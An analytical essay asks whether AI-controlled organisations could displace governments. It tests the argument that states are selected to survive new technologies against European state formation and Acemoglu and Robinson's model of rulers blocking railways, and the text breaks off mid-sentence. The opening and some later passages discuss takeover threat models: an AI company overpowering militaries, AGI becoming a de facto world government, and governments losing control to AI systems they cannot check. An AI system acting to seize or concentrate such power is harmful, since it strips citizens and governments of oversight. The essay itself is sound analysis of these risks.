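# Whether AI-Enabled Organisations Could Displace Governments, and What Keeps States in Power

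## The argument that states are selected to survive new technologies

Governments could in principle lose their power to organisations that control very capable artificial intelligence. Most writers on the subject have in mind a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable AI models of its time. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that one such company could come to threaten even the US military if its AI pulled far enough ahead of its rivals'. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* sets out a wider range of outcomes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Progress might hit bottlenecks, competitors might catch up and governments might cope without much trouble, or the first project to succeed might become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it.

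States have survived gunpowder, printing, steam power, radio, nuclear weapons and the internet, and they still govern nearly all the inhabited land on Earth. This record counts against the more alarming forecasts. One argument is that it reflects more than luck, because over centuries technological revolutions eliminated the states that could not withstand them, and those that remain are mostly good at dealing with challengers. If that is right, an AI company with political ambitions would face opponents that are hard to beat.

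### States, governments and the ways they lose power

A state is the organisation that holds a near-monopoly of force over a territory and taxes it. This definition is adapted from the sociologist Max Weber, who required a successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate force. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), a statistical study of Europe between 1100 and 1790, weakens this to a "quasi-monopoly" because no real state matches Weber's ideal. It treats the capacity to tax as evidence that an organisation has a quasi-monopoly. A government is the people and offices that run a state at a given time, so a state can outlast its governments, as the French state has outlasted two empires and four republics.

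A government is displaced when it loses its effective power to another organisation, whether or not its offices survive. This can happen through overthrow, in which a rival removes the government by force or the threat of force. It can also happen through capture, in which an organisation that the government is supposed to govern comes to control the government's decisions. Capture is harder to see than overthrow because ministers, courts and elections carry on as before.

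A government can also lose a function when someone else starts doing the work that people used to need it for, and authority shifts to whoever does that work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* gives ride-sharing as a small example. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and much of the rule-making over drivers and passengers moved from a public commission to private platforms with their own rating systems. New York's government still kept its police, courts and taxes, so the example matters only if the same thing can happen to more central functions.

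Governments depend on their citizens for tax revenue, for soldiers and police, and for the staff of the legal system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how AI could come to supply all of these. A government could then rule without asking much of its citizens, who would lose their leverage over it. But it would depend on AI systems and the profits they generate, so whoever controls those systems would have the leverage over it that taxpayers and soldiers once had, and the government may later lose its own.

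### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the case against displacement has four premises and a conclusion:

1. New technologies repeatedly give organisations outside the government enough wealth, force or influence to challenge it.
2. States differ in how they respond. Some absorb the challenger, some block it, and some let it grow until it can overturn them.
3. States that let challengers overturn them disappear, or the victors remake them on a different model.
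4. The states that remain after several technological revolutions therefore tend to be good at absorbing or blocking challengers.
5. AI companies are challengers of this kind, so they are unlikely to displace the states that exist today.

Absorption means a state makes a challenger or its technology serve it, through law, contract, tax or ownership. Blocking means a state prevents a technology or an organisation from growing, through bans, licensing or force. A state can do both to the same company, for instance by buying its products but forbidding it to sell them abroad.

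The argument has no canonical text. Its parts come from political science, theories of cultural evolution and recent commentary on AI, which tends to state something close to the conclusion without the premises. *AI researchers don't understand the state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating AI's future as a game between companies in which governments play no active part. Some of those companies' supporters expect the winner to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. That would require control over every government on Earth, and the post asks why governments would allow it. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, an essay about a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, reaches a similar view from the state's monopoly of force. It argues that no state lets private citizens own nuclear bombs, so none will leave frontier AI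 in private hands once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

The essay claims only that states will *try* to seize control. It also describes a scenario in which they fail and the US government survives as one more "legacy organization" under the owners of superhuman AI. Since a strong motive to resist does not ensure success, the selection argument is meant to give a separate reason to expect it: states unable to seize control have mostly been weeded out already.

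Premise 1 gives the argument little support unless it leaves out technological revolutions that were never much of a threat to states. Dourado, in *Technologies of control and resistance*, distinguishes inventions that add points of control, which a government or a monopoly can use, from inventions that help people evade control, such as 3D printers and portable solar panels. Some of the largest technological changes in history did more for governments than for their rivals. Lindvall (2017) cites the historian Samuel Finer, who held that the modern state became possible only through the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, and the sociologist Michael Mann, who linked the same technologies at least indirectly to an enormous growth in what states could do inside their borders.

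### What selection needs

Selection among states occurs when some kinds of state survive, or are copied, more often than others, which changes the kinds that exist. It has three requirements. States must vary in some trait, here the ability to absorb or block challengers. That variation must affect survival. And the trait must persist from one technological revolution to the next, or it cannot accumulate.

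The requirement most open to doubt is that states' traits persist. States pass on their traits through laws, armies, tax offices, habits and the examples of their neighbours, rather than through genes. Some of these last for centuries, but others change with the ruler. For example, a ruler may block a useful invention because it makes losing power more likely, a motive that *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* calls the political replacement effect. Such a motive can come and go within one reign. The fact that a state fought off a challenger in 1850 is therefore not proof that it would do so in 1950.

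Survival is only loosely connected to the skill that premise 4 describes. A trait can spread by imitation without any state disappearing, and a weak state can last for a long time because its neighbours accept it as legitimate. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, explains the victory of territorial states over Europe's city-states and leagues of cities by several mechanisms working together. Territorial states were more efficient competitors. Their rulers preferred to deal with other territorial rulers, who could make and keep promises on behalf of their subjects. People elsewhere imitated the successful model or moved their loyalty to it.

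Spruyt also warns against inferring an institution's function from the fact that it exists. He recommends comparing it with the alternatives that people had at the time. The political theorist Bagg (2017) develops a related worry in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* When biologists cannot connect a trait to survival, they fall back on drift, the random rise and fall of traits that don't affect survival. Bagg grants, for the sake of argument, that every social practice is an adaptation, but still thinks that a Darwinian approach will rarely teach social scientists anything new, because too many pressures act on a society at once and nobody can rerun history to separate them. The claim that states survive because they were selected to is therefore incomplete until someone names the trait that was selected and shows that it helped states survive.

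Selection might act on the state as a form of organisation, on particular states, or on particular governments, and one of these can easily survive when another does not. Napoleon ended the last of the old Italian city-states, for example, and the state as a form emerged stronger. The evidence for selection is strongest for the form, since states did replace several other ways of organising power. But people who worry about AI companies are mostly worried about their own government and whether it will keep answering to them.

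The state could survive as a form of organisation even if the outcome were a disaster for everyone living under it. If a company overthrew a government, took command of its armed forces and taxed its population, the company would then be a state by the definition above. The claim that "states always win" would remain true, because the form would have survived another technological revolution.

### A worked example

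A simple example shows how much selection could do under favourable conditions. Of 100 states, half resist displacement and half permit it. Resisters survive each technological revolution with probability 0.9. Permitters survive with probability 0.5 in one version of the example and 0.8 in a milder version. The two groups are otherwise identical, no new states appear, and no state switches groups.

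| Revolutions so far | Resisters left | Permitters left (at 0.5) | Resisters' share | Permitters left (at 0.8) | Resisters' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 25 | 64% | 40 | 53% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 76% | 32 | 56% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 6.3 | 85% | 25.6 | 59% |

When permitting is very dangerous, resisters make up about 85% of the survivors after three revolutions. A randomly chosen state has a 70% chance of surviving the first revolution, while a randomly chosen survivor of the first three has an 84% chance of surviving the fourth. When permitting is only somewhat dangerous, resisters make up about 59% of the survivors, and the average chance of survival rises only from 85% to just under 86%. The argument therefore works only if several past revolutions were deadly to the states that handled them badly. Even then, about 27% of the resisters have fallen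 by the end of the third revolution.

In the stronger version of the example, the share of states lost in each round falls from 30% to 24%, then 19%, then 16%, because the fragile ones go first. If this simple kind of selection were the main influence on how long real states last, older states should be safer than young ones. But Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that in premodern societies the risk of a state ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. Their data covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The finding does not refute the argument, because most of these states ended for reasons unrelated to new technology. It does suggest that something weakens states in their first two centuries faster than the removal of weak ones improves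 the average, so a state's long survival is poor evidence that it is growing stronger.

### Three objections

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a risk only from those who survived it. The blog Farnam Street illustrates it with Cicero's story of Diagoras, a sceptic whose companion showed him pictures of people said to have been saved from the sea by prayer. Diagoras asked, "where are those painted who were shipwrecked?" Looking only at today's states risks the same error. Suppose there were 100 states, none especially good at resisting challengers, and each had a 70% chance of surviving each technological revolution by luck alone. After three revolutions, about 34 would remain, each still with a 30% chance of falling in the next one. Their histories would look just like those of states that selection had made more resilient. Telling luck from selection requires checking whether the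 states that fell had permitted challengers more often than the states that lasted.

This objection shows that the survival of today's states is not, on its own, evidence of selection, though selection may still occur.

A second difficulty is that there have been too few trials. Perhaps a handful of technological changes have been large enough to put states in general at risk, and a state with an even chance of surviving each one would still survive three of them one time in eight. States also invade, ally with and copy one another, so a hundred states going through industrialisation provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials would.

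The changed environment is, I think it fair to say, the objection that would matter most even if history had vindicated every earlier premise.

In the example of the 100 states, the fourth revolution might test a different trait, which half of the resisters and half of the permitters happen to have. States with the new trait survive with probability 0.9 and states without it with probability 0.5. The survivors' average chance is then 70%, the same as before any selection, whether resisters are 85% of them or 59%. If only 30% of resisters have the new trait, against 70% of permitters, the average in the stronger version drops to about 64%, so three rounds of selection have left the population less likely to survive than it was at the start. Bagg notes more generally that a change in the environment can make a once-useful trait harmful.

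AI may test a different trait from the ones that helped states survive earlier technologies. Past challengers needed workers, soldiers and premises, which a state could tax, conscript, arrest or seize. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that earlier technologies mostly added to what people could do, while AI could replace them across much of a state's own work. A government whose police and tax office ran on a company's models would need to be able to check what those models were doing and to manage without them. States got little practice at either from dealing with rebels and powerful railway owners. But AI companies still have staff whom police can arrest, bank accounts that courts can freeze, and data centres on some state's territory. As long as the companies' power depends on people and places within a government's reach, the skills states used against earlier challengers still apply.

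## Territorial states, city-states and leagues in Europe, 1100 to 1900

Europe is the best-documented case of different kinds of political organisation competing for the same land, taxes and trade. Around the year 1000 the continent had nothing like a centralised national state. *The Emergence of European States* (Merchants and Mechanics, 2018) quotes a description of the period in which private armies existed across much of Europe, and the pope and two emperors claimed most of Italy, though almost every important city there ran its own affairs. By 1900 territorial states held nearly all of the continent.

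Trade revived and towns grew rich, but the feudal order suited them badly. France alone had perhaps 300 mints, and local lords profited from manipulating weights and measures. Spruyt identifies three kinds of organisation that had emerged by the early fourteenth century and could serve towns better. In territorial states such as France and England, one ruler claimed final authority within fixed borders. City-states, most of them in Italy, had borders but often no clear hierarchy inside them. City-leagues had neither fixed borders nor a clear hierarchy. The most powerful league, the Hanseatic League or Hansa, joined between 160 and 200 towns and monopolised most of northern Europe's trade.

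Historians and political scientists still disagree about why the territorial states won. The disagreement matters for the selection argument, because whatever made them win is the trait that selection favoured.

### War and its rising cost

The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who summed it up as "war made the state, and the state made war". It begins with changes on the battlefield. *War, Trade, and State Formation* (Spruyt, 2007) describes how massed infantry and English archers began to defeat mounted knights from the early fourteenth century. Each foot soldier was cheap, while equipping one knight took, by some calculations, the labour of 500 commoners. But the new armies were much larger and expected pay, whereas a feudal vassal had normally owed his lord forty days' service a year. Gunpowder then raised the cost of war again. Siege cannon could break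 the best walls of the time, as the Ottomans showed at Constantinople in 1453, so rulers built more elaborate and expensive fortifications.

Rulers had to tax and borrow to pay for all this, and some could do so much more easily than others. Stuurman (1995), in *A Millennium of European State Formation*, sets out Tilly's comparison. Monarchies that relied mainly on coercion had authority and large populations but lacked capital. City-states had capital and efficient government but too few people. The eventual winners combined all of these, which Tilly called "capitalized coercion". They won wars, took land from the losers, taxed it and used the proceeds in the next war. During the Thirty Years' War, for example, Sweden extracted so much from conquered German territories that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home.

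Tilly's evidence included rough counts of the remaining independent polities. Stuurman gives over 1,000 around 900 to 1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century. The counts for 1500 disagree, partly because many principalities and towns in the Holy Roman Empire were not fully independent. First Things' *State-formation* takes a figure of 500 from Tilly's 1975 book. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) cites a later estimate of 200, falling to as few as 25 in 1918. Its own data contain 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790.

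If the last pair of figures is roughly right, the number of states fell by less than a fifth during the three centuries in which gunpowder armies spread. Most of the decline came later, in the century or so after the French Revolution. Stuurman likewise dates the absorption of almost all the city-states to between 1750 and 1850, which is late for an explanation based on cannon and fortifications.

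The theory has other gaps. Spruyt notes that Norman administrators and French kings were already building effective institutions in the thirteenth century, before the great changes in military technology. He also doubts Tilly's comparison of early states to protection rackets, in which kings won because they sold protection most efficiently. He argues that if subjects did not care who protected them, many warlords should have been able to become kings, but dynasties lasted. Stuurman considers war and the balance between capital and coercion necessary but not sufficient to explain why European states took different forms.

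Many studies of European state-building look only at great powers, which can cause survivorship bias. *Elements in a Theory of State-Building* (Bakka, 1996) avoids this by comparing two polities that lasted, the Netherlands and Brandenburg-Prussia, with two that did not, Bavaria and Württemberg. Around 1740 the Netherlands and Prussia had armies of the same size relative to their populations. Bavaria's rulers were as ambitious as Prussia's, but in the wars of the early eighteenth century their army never exceeded 20,000 men and depended on French subsidies. The rulers had left taxation to a committee of the old assembly and could not raise revenue on the Prussian scale.

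Four cases are too few to establish a general rule. Bakka also defines success as continuous independence from 1536 to 1914, which the Netherlands meets only if one disregards Napoleon's annexation of it in 1810. Still, the comparison makes Tilly's trait more precise. Bavaria's diplomacy did not make up for its lack of institutions that turn a country's wealth into soldiers.

### How the Hanseatic League lost

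Leagues of cities could raise large armies too. In 1385 the Swabian League, an alliance of southern German towns, fielded more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry, according to *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*. Three years later it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller army of allied lords, partly because some forty commissioners, each representing a city, had to agree before the army could manoeuvre.

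Spruyt finds the same weakness throughout the Hansa's affairs. Its towns never agreed on a currency, so Brandenburg talers, Lübeck marks, Rhenish guilders and Flemish pounds all circulated. Each town also kept its own weights and measures because it gained from manipulating them. French kings, by contrast, had cut the number of mints in their realm from about 300 to about 30 by the early fourteenth century. Hanseatic merchants fell back on family ties to make sure partners kept their word. The league forbade marriage to outsiders, and a merchant who went into business with one could lose two fingers.

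The lack of a central authority did more damage abroad, because foreign kings had little reason to trust the Hansa when it claimed benefits for all its towns without accepting responsibility for them. When the Hansa made peace with England in 1437, its Prussian towns refused to sign, but the league insisted that they still receive the English concessions. In the sixteenth century English negotiators asked for a list of member towns so that they could tell which ships were entitled to Hanseatic privileges. The league refused, fearing that the English would make separate deals with individual towns. When England complained of piracy by members, the league replied that it had no control over them.

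At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the Hansa but let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as individual cities. Spruyt concludes that the league was excluded more because of its form than because of any lack of resources, since the three cities were weaker than the league had been. He concedes that excluding the Hansa at the height of its power would have been difficult.

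Recognition of this kind is a form of selection because it affects which organisations survive. An organisation that cannot sign treaties has trouble securing its trading rights, and its members have a reason to leave and negotiate for themselves. Imitation is also a form of selection, since a prince who adopts a neighbour's courts and currency laws increases the number of territorial states. War may not be the usual way states form. Cederman and colleagues cite research by Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang, which found that states in Korea and Japan formed between 400 and 800 through learning and emulation rather than military competition.

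The Hansa is also the closest case in this record to a commercial organisation with power over states. It controlled trade that they wanted, and in England it won privileges that exempted it from parliamentary statutes. But its merchants depended on access to foreign ports, and rulers could divide its towns by treating them differently. Denmark's king once claimed that certain privileges belonged to the towns around Lübeck and not to the Prussian ones, although the agreement covered the whole league. The Prussians wrongly concluded that their allies had made a separate deal. This tactic works on a loose confederation but would have been less useful against an organisation with a single board of directors, such as the later chartered companies.

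City-states had less trouble being recognised than leagues because they accepted territorial limits and could negotiate for themselves. This may be why so many of them outlasted the leagues. Spruyt dates the marked decline of both to the mid-seventeenth century, but on Stuurman's dates most city-states survived for at least another hundred years, so a form of organisation can evidently lose its importance long before it disappears.

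### Did large states survive better?

Tilly and Spruyt both worked mainly from selected cases. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, the political scientist Scott Abramson instead mapped all the European states he could identify between 1100 and 1790. He counted a territory as a state only if it could tax, had its own executive and was not occupied by a foreign power. He counted lands under the same executive as a single state, however scattered they were.

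The definition of a state affects which events can count as selection. Abramson treats the Hansa as an association of states, much like a modern international organisation. Lübeck enters his data as a state in 1226, when it gained the right to collect its own taxes and tolls. The league's collapse therefore does not count as the death of a state, although for Spruyt it is one of the main events to explain.

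Abramson found that the average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to about 71,000 in 1790, as Tilly's theory would suggest. But a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from roughly 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. Small states also survived better. Among states that had already lasted a century, a state at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This relationship did not change significantly when gunpowder armies arrived.

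His explanation is that before mass conscription, a rich city could hire soldiers and buy cannon like anyone else, and some cities were very rich. Fifteenth-century Venice had 60% more revenue than France and more than twice as much as England. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, while the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War numbered about 14,000.

Abramson argues that towns caused Europe's political fragmentation by creating this wealth. Towns and small states occurred together, but small states might have encouraged towns to grow, or something else might have produced both. To separate these possibilities, he used the climate. Cereals such as wheat grow best at a particular temperature, and places closer to it could feed larger towns. Rulers had no influence over the temperature, so the way states formed could not have caused the differences in town size that came from the climate.

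He divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and estimated that doubling a square's urban population added between 0.37 and 0.88 of a state to it. The method assumes that climate affected the number of states only through towns, which is hard to prove. But he calculated that the result would remain statistically significant even if climate had a direct effect up to 36% as large as the estimated effect of towns.

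The finding about survival is more vulnerable because it depends on what counts as the death of a state. Abramson recorded a state as dead if another had clearly absorbed it, so a state that joined a larger one through marriage or inheritance is counted the same way as one that was conquered.

Cederman and colleagues addressed this by matching Abramson's borders to data on 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790. For each transfer of land, they checked whether the two states had recently fought on opposite sides. By this measure, Prussia and Russia grew mainly through war. France gained somewhat more land peacefully. The Habsburgs, famous for gaining land through marriage, took large territories from the Ottomans by force.

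They also measured how concentrated Europe's territory was. If $s_i$ is state $i$'s share of the total area, concentration is

$$C = \sum_i s_i^2,$$

which is the probability that two places chosen at random belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. This is compatible with a shrinking median. Suppose ten equal states give way to one state with half the land and fifty states with 1% each. Concentration rises from 0.10 to about 0.26, while the median state shrinks to a tenth of its former size.

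Their main analysis compared every pair of states in each five-year period, giving more than three million observations. The larger a state was relative to its opponent, the more land it gained from it, and this advantage was much greater in wartime than in peacetime. States that had already gained land through war also went on to gain more. This second pattern held when the researchers compared each pair only with itself at other times. In the equivalent test on individual states, the estimate was too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence that conquest leads to further conquest is good but not uniform.

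They confirmed that large states died more often overall. Small states were far more likely than large ones to die in wartime but less likely to die in peacetime, when dynastic unions were among the causes. War on its own was only weakly associated with state death, and they found little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process driven purely by conquest.

Both studies can be right, because war enlarged the great powers without eliminating most small states before 1790. This gives limited support to the selection argument, whose third premise requires states that handle a revolution badly to disappear or be remade. Many states that could never have matched France's population survived for three centuries after siege cannon spread.

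France then introduced mass conscription during its revolutionary wars, and money became a poorer substitute for soldiers. Territorial concentration jumped during the Napoleonic wars and stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century, as industrialisation changed warfare again. Venice had survived the entire gunpowder era largely because its wealth could buy armies, but that was no longer enough, and it fell to Napoleon in 1797.

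### Has selection relaxed since 1945?

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that it became very rare after 1945 for one state to end another's independence by force. She attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest. Spruyt adds that nuclear weapons made war between great powers unwinnable and that countries no longer need more territory to become rich.

The number of independent states has almost quadrupled since the Second World War. In Europe, territorial concentration fell to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, a level last seen in the early seventeenth century.

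Most of the new states did not have to win independence through the prolonged warfare that Tilly described. Colonial powers withdrew, and other governments recognised the borders they left behind. Many of these states have weak administrations, and some do not control all the armed groups on their territory. Recognition, which helped to end the Hansa in 1648, has since 1945 preserved states that might not have survived in early modern Europe.

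Conquest therefore eliminates far fewer weak states than it once did, though that could change. Cederman and colleagues point to Russia's difficulties in Ukraine after its 2022 invasion as evidence that large-scale conquest remains hard. Older states may still have the tax offices and armies that centuries of war produced. But a state that had lost its ability to resist a powerful challenger since 1945 would probably still exist, because few challengers have attempted conquest in that time. Roughly three-quarters of today's states are also too young to have gone through the earlier competition. The state's near-universal spread shows that governments copied and recognised the form, but it is much weaker evidence of how well each state works.

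### Surviving states and displaced governments

Even at its fiercest, competition between states did not protect the people who governed them. In seventeenth-century Brandenburg, the core of what became Prussia, the elector, or ruling prince, shared power with the Estates, an assembly that controlled taxation. In 1653 the Estates voted Elector Frederick William money for an army. Bakka writes that when the grant expired, he used the army to keep collecting the tax without their consent. He then used it to force the assemblies in his other territories to submit, and his dynasty built a bureaucracy that answered only to the crown.

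Judged by whether the state survived, this was a success, since Prussia became a great power and later unified Germany. The Estates, however, were displaced by an armed force they had paid for. Their leverage had depended on the elector needing their money, and they lost it once his soldiers could collect the money themselves.

The Dutch assembly, the States General, took the opposite course. It ruled for two centuries while maintaining an army as large, relative to population, as Prussia's, and constantly feared a coup by the princes of Orange. Both states competed successfully with their rivals. This competition favoured countries that could pay for a strong army, whether an assembly or a prince commanded it, so a state could survive even if the people who had funded its army lost control of it.

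## Why some rulers blocked railways and factories and others did not

Europe's wars had favoured rulers who could pay for large armies, and in the nineteenth century industry offered a new source of revenue. Manufacturing output in Europe and North America grew more than tenfold between 1830 and 1913. Yet several of Europe's most powerful rulers spent decades trying to keep railways and factories out of their countries.

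*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, attributes resistance to railways and factories to rulers' fear that a useful innovation will remove them from power, which it calls the political replacement effect. If so, a state's response to a new technology depends on how secure its ruler feels at the time, and may not be the lasting trait that the selection argument requires.

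### Who resisted and who did not

Nicholas I of Russia came to the throne in 1825 during a failed revolt by army officers. His finance minister rejected plans for railways because he thought they encouraged "frequent and useless travel" and fostered a restless spirit. Officials feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that trains would let them move around. At least two railway lines opened during Nicholas's reign, a short one to the palace at Tsarskoye Selo in 1837 and the government's line from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1851, though Acemoglu and Robinson count only one. Russia's network was still tiny compared with Britain's when he died in 1855.

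In the Habsburg Empire, later Austria-Hungary, Emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". He and his officials had watched the French Revolution and expected large factories to create a working class that would repeat it. The empire had no steam railway until after his death in 1835, and his successor's government remained hostile to industry until the revolution of 1848.

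Britain's landowners also stood to lose from industrialisation, because it reduced the value of land. They controlled Parliament but did not use it to stop the factories. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr, 1992) argues that British workers and craftsmen resisted machines as people did elsewhere, and that Britain's advantage was a government that consistently sided with innovators. In 1809, for example, Parliament repealed a 1551 law against the gig mill, a machine for finishing cloth. French artisans had more success, using sabotage and arson to keep a pulping machine out of papermaking for much of the eighteenth century.

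Prussia's landed nobles, the Junkers, opposed factories in the east during the first half of the nineteenth century, and the government was suspicious of railways. They changed their minds after 1848, when the Junkers allied with industrialists in what historians call the coalition of iron and rye. The Junkers later got tariffs on imported grain. The constitution of the new German Empire gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, which its conservative elite could use to block laws it disliked.

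The United States had no comparable aristocracy outside the South. Just before independence, between 50% and 80% of white men could vote, compared with 10% to 15% of men in Britain. Politicians competed for their votes, and federal and state governments subsidised railways heavily.

Acemoglu and Robinson think the tsar might well have preferred industry if he had been sure of staying in power to tax it. Nobody could credibly promise to compensate him for losing power, because he would then be unable to enforce the promise. Greed can't explain his resistance, since he could have taxed a richer country. Security alone can't explain who resisted either, since British and German landowners were secure and American politicians could lose office at the next election, but all of them let industry grow.

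### The ruler's choice

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler taxes citizens who produce a total output of $A$. The ruler decides whether to adopt a free new technology that would multiply output by $\alpha > 1$. Everyone then learns how much it would cost to replace him, and the citizens decide whether to do so. If they replace him, the new ruler makes his own decision about the technology. Whoever is in power at the end of the period collects the taxes.

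A newcomer always adopts the technology, because he has already won power and higher output brings him more tax revenue. The incumbent has to consider how his decision will affect whether citizens replace him.

The cost of replacing the ruler, as a share of output, is partly random. It can be negative if he is so incompetent that the country gains by removing him. If he has adopted the technology, the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $\mu-\tfrac12$ and $\mu+\tfrac12$, so $\mu$ measures his advantage from being in office. If he has refused, the range is $\gamma\mu-\tfrac12$ to $\gamma\mu+\tfrac12$, where $\gamma$ is at least 1. A high $\gamma$ means that innovation would destroy much of his advantage.

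If the ruler has adopted the technology, the citizens will have it whether or not they keep him, so they replace him only if the cost of doing so is below zero. He survives with probability $\tfrac12+\mu$. If he has refused, replacing him brings them the technology, which is worth $\alpha-1$ as a share of output. They therefore replace him whenever the cost is below $\alpha-1$, and he survives with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma\mu-(\alpha-1)$.

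Power is worth $\alpha$ times as much to a ruler who adopts the technology and survives, because he has more output to tax. He therefore adopts it when

$$\alpha P\left[\tfrac12+\mu\right] \ge P\left[\tfrac12+\gamma\mu-(\alpha-1)\right],$$

where $P$ keeps each probability between 0 and 1 by replacing negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

Suppose that the technology raises output by 10%, so $\alpha=1.1$, and that refusing it doubles the ruler's advantage, so $\gamma=2$.

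| Ruler's advantage $\mu$ | Chance of survival if he adopts | Chance of survival if he refuses | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 0.88 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The ruler with no advantage is in a similar position to an American politician. His citizens can easily replace him with someone who will give them the technology, so refusing it would only make him less safe. The ruler in the bottom row can't lose power whatever he does, so he takes the extra revenue. The ruler in the middle row is completely safe if nothing changes, but adopting the technology gives him a one-in-five chance of losing everything, and 10% more revenue doesn't make up for that risk.

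With these numbers, rulers block the technology when $\mu$ is between about 0.17 and 0.41. If the technology raised output by 17% instead of 10%, even the ruler in the middle row would adopt it, partly because his revenue would be higher and partly because citizens would be more willing to overthrow a ruler who denied them the larger gain. If $\gamma$ were 1, so that innovation did not weaken the ruler, no ruler would block it.

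Acemoglu and Robinson extend the model to include income that a ruler gets from his position and that does not grow with technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. This income gives him more to lose if he falls from power but no more to gain from innovation, so he has more reason to block it. They think this helps explain why the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary, where the nobility still profited from feudal labour, blocked railways and factories. An educated workforce gives a ruler less reason to block industry because it increases what he can gain from it.

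The model is easier to fit to history than to test, because nobody has measured $\mu$ or $\gamma$ for Nicholas I, and Acemoglu and Robinson infer them from cases whose outcomes they already know. For example, they suggest that Chinese and Ottoman elites may have been secure as long as nothing changed, but add that these elites often faced serious threats anyway. Prussia is more persuasive evidence because the same landed class, the Junkers, opposed industry when their position was uncertain and accepted it after securing a political settlement. But the industrial growth of Britain and France may have changed their minds as much as the settlement did.

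### Rulers selected for conditions that no longer exist

Innovation can weaken a ruler by making his rivals rich, as factories enriched merchants and manufacturers. It can also make his knowledge of his enemies obsolete. Suppose a king has 12 regiments and 12 provinces, and knows that only three of the provinces are likely to rebel. He can station four regiments in each of those three. If a new technology creates winners and losers in unpredictable places, he may have to station one regiment in every province instead.

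Another cause Acemoglu and Robinson mention, which bears directly on the selection argument, is that a ruler is "selected" for the current environment. He is in power because he has beaten his challengers so far, so he is probably better than most at dealing with challengers of that sort. When an innovation changes the environment, he loses this advantage, and how well he suits the new conditions is a matter of chance.

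A simple calculation shows how much a new technology could weaken a ruler. Suppose that the ruler and his challengers each have a level of ability drawn at random from the same distribution, and that the more able one always wins. A ruler who has beaten three challengers is the best of four people, so he has a four-in-five chance of beating the next. If a new technology makes the contest depend on a different ability, unrelated to the old one, his past wins no longer help predict the result, and his chance falls to one in two.

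A completely fresh start is an extreme assumption, because tax offices, courts and police forces are useful against many kinds of challenger. The Junkers, for example, used their old political power to gain a good position in an industrial economy. If some of the ruler's ability carries over, his chance will be between one in two and four in five. The fourth premise of the selection argument, that surviving states are good at handling challengers, therefore holds only to the extent that new challengers resemble old ones.

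In the model, the interests of a government can also differ from those of its state. If citizens overthrow a ruler for blocking a technology, the new ruler adopts it, and the state becomes richer and perhaps harder to conquer. A state with a long record of absorbing new technologies may have that record because its governments were repeatedly displaced.

### Overthrow from within or defeat from outside

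Russia's government changed course after losing the Crimean War (1853–1856) to Britain, France and their allies. Alexander II, Nicholas's successor, concluded that technological backwardness had left the country open to attack. He began building railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and introduced a Western-style legal system.

The reforms produced the dangers that Nicholas's officials had feared. Industry grew quickly and created an urban working class, which took part in a wave of strikes in 1902 and 1903 and then in the revolution of 1905. The monarchy fell in 1917. Acemoglu and Robinson think this confirms that the old elite was right to fear industrialisation.

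Japan faced the same choice at almost the same time. The Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers, had almost completely prohibited overseas trade. Britain's defeat of China in 1842 alarmed the Japanese elite, and in 1853 an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay. The shogunate began to industrialise in response, but its opponents overthrew it in 1868 and restored the emperor as a figurehead. The historian Philip Curtin, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, thought policy would probably have been similar whichever side won.

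Japan's new leaders tried to industrialise without the political risks. They took power away from the great lords, who had kept their own armies, and left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the government. They also copied Prussia's constitution, including an upper house reserved largely for the elite. The Japanese state came out of the crisis much stronger, but the government that had first met the American ships fell within 15 years.

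To include such threats in their model, Acemoglu and Robinson suppose that a foreign power may invade and that it is more likely to succeed against a poorer country. Let $s$ be the strength of the threat, which combines the foreign power's technology with its ability to attack. The ruler escapes conquest with probability $P[\alpha/s]$ if he adopts the new technology and $P[1/s]$ if he refuses. He now adopts it when

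$$\alpha P\left[\tfrac12+\mu\right]P\left[\frac{\alpha}{s}\right] \ge P\left[\tfrac12+\gamma\mu-(\alpha-1)\right]P\left[\frac{1}{s}\right].$$

Take a ruler with $\mu=0.2$ and keep the other numbers from the earlier example. Without a foreign threat he refuses, by 0.80 to 0.77. If $s=1.25$, he adopts, by 0.68 to 0.64. But adopting does not make him safe:

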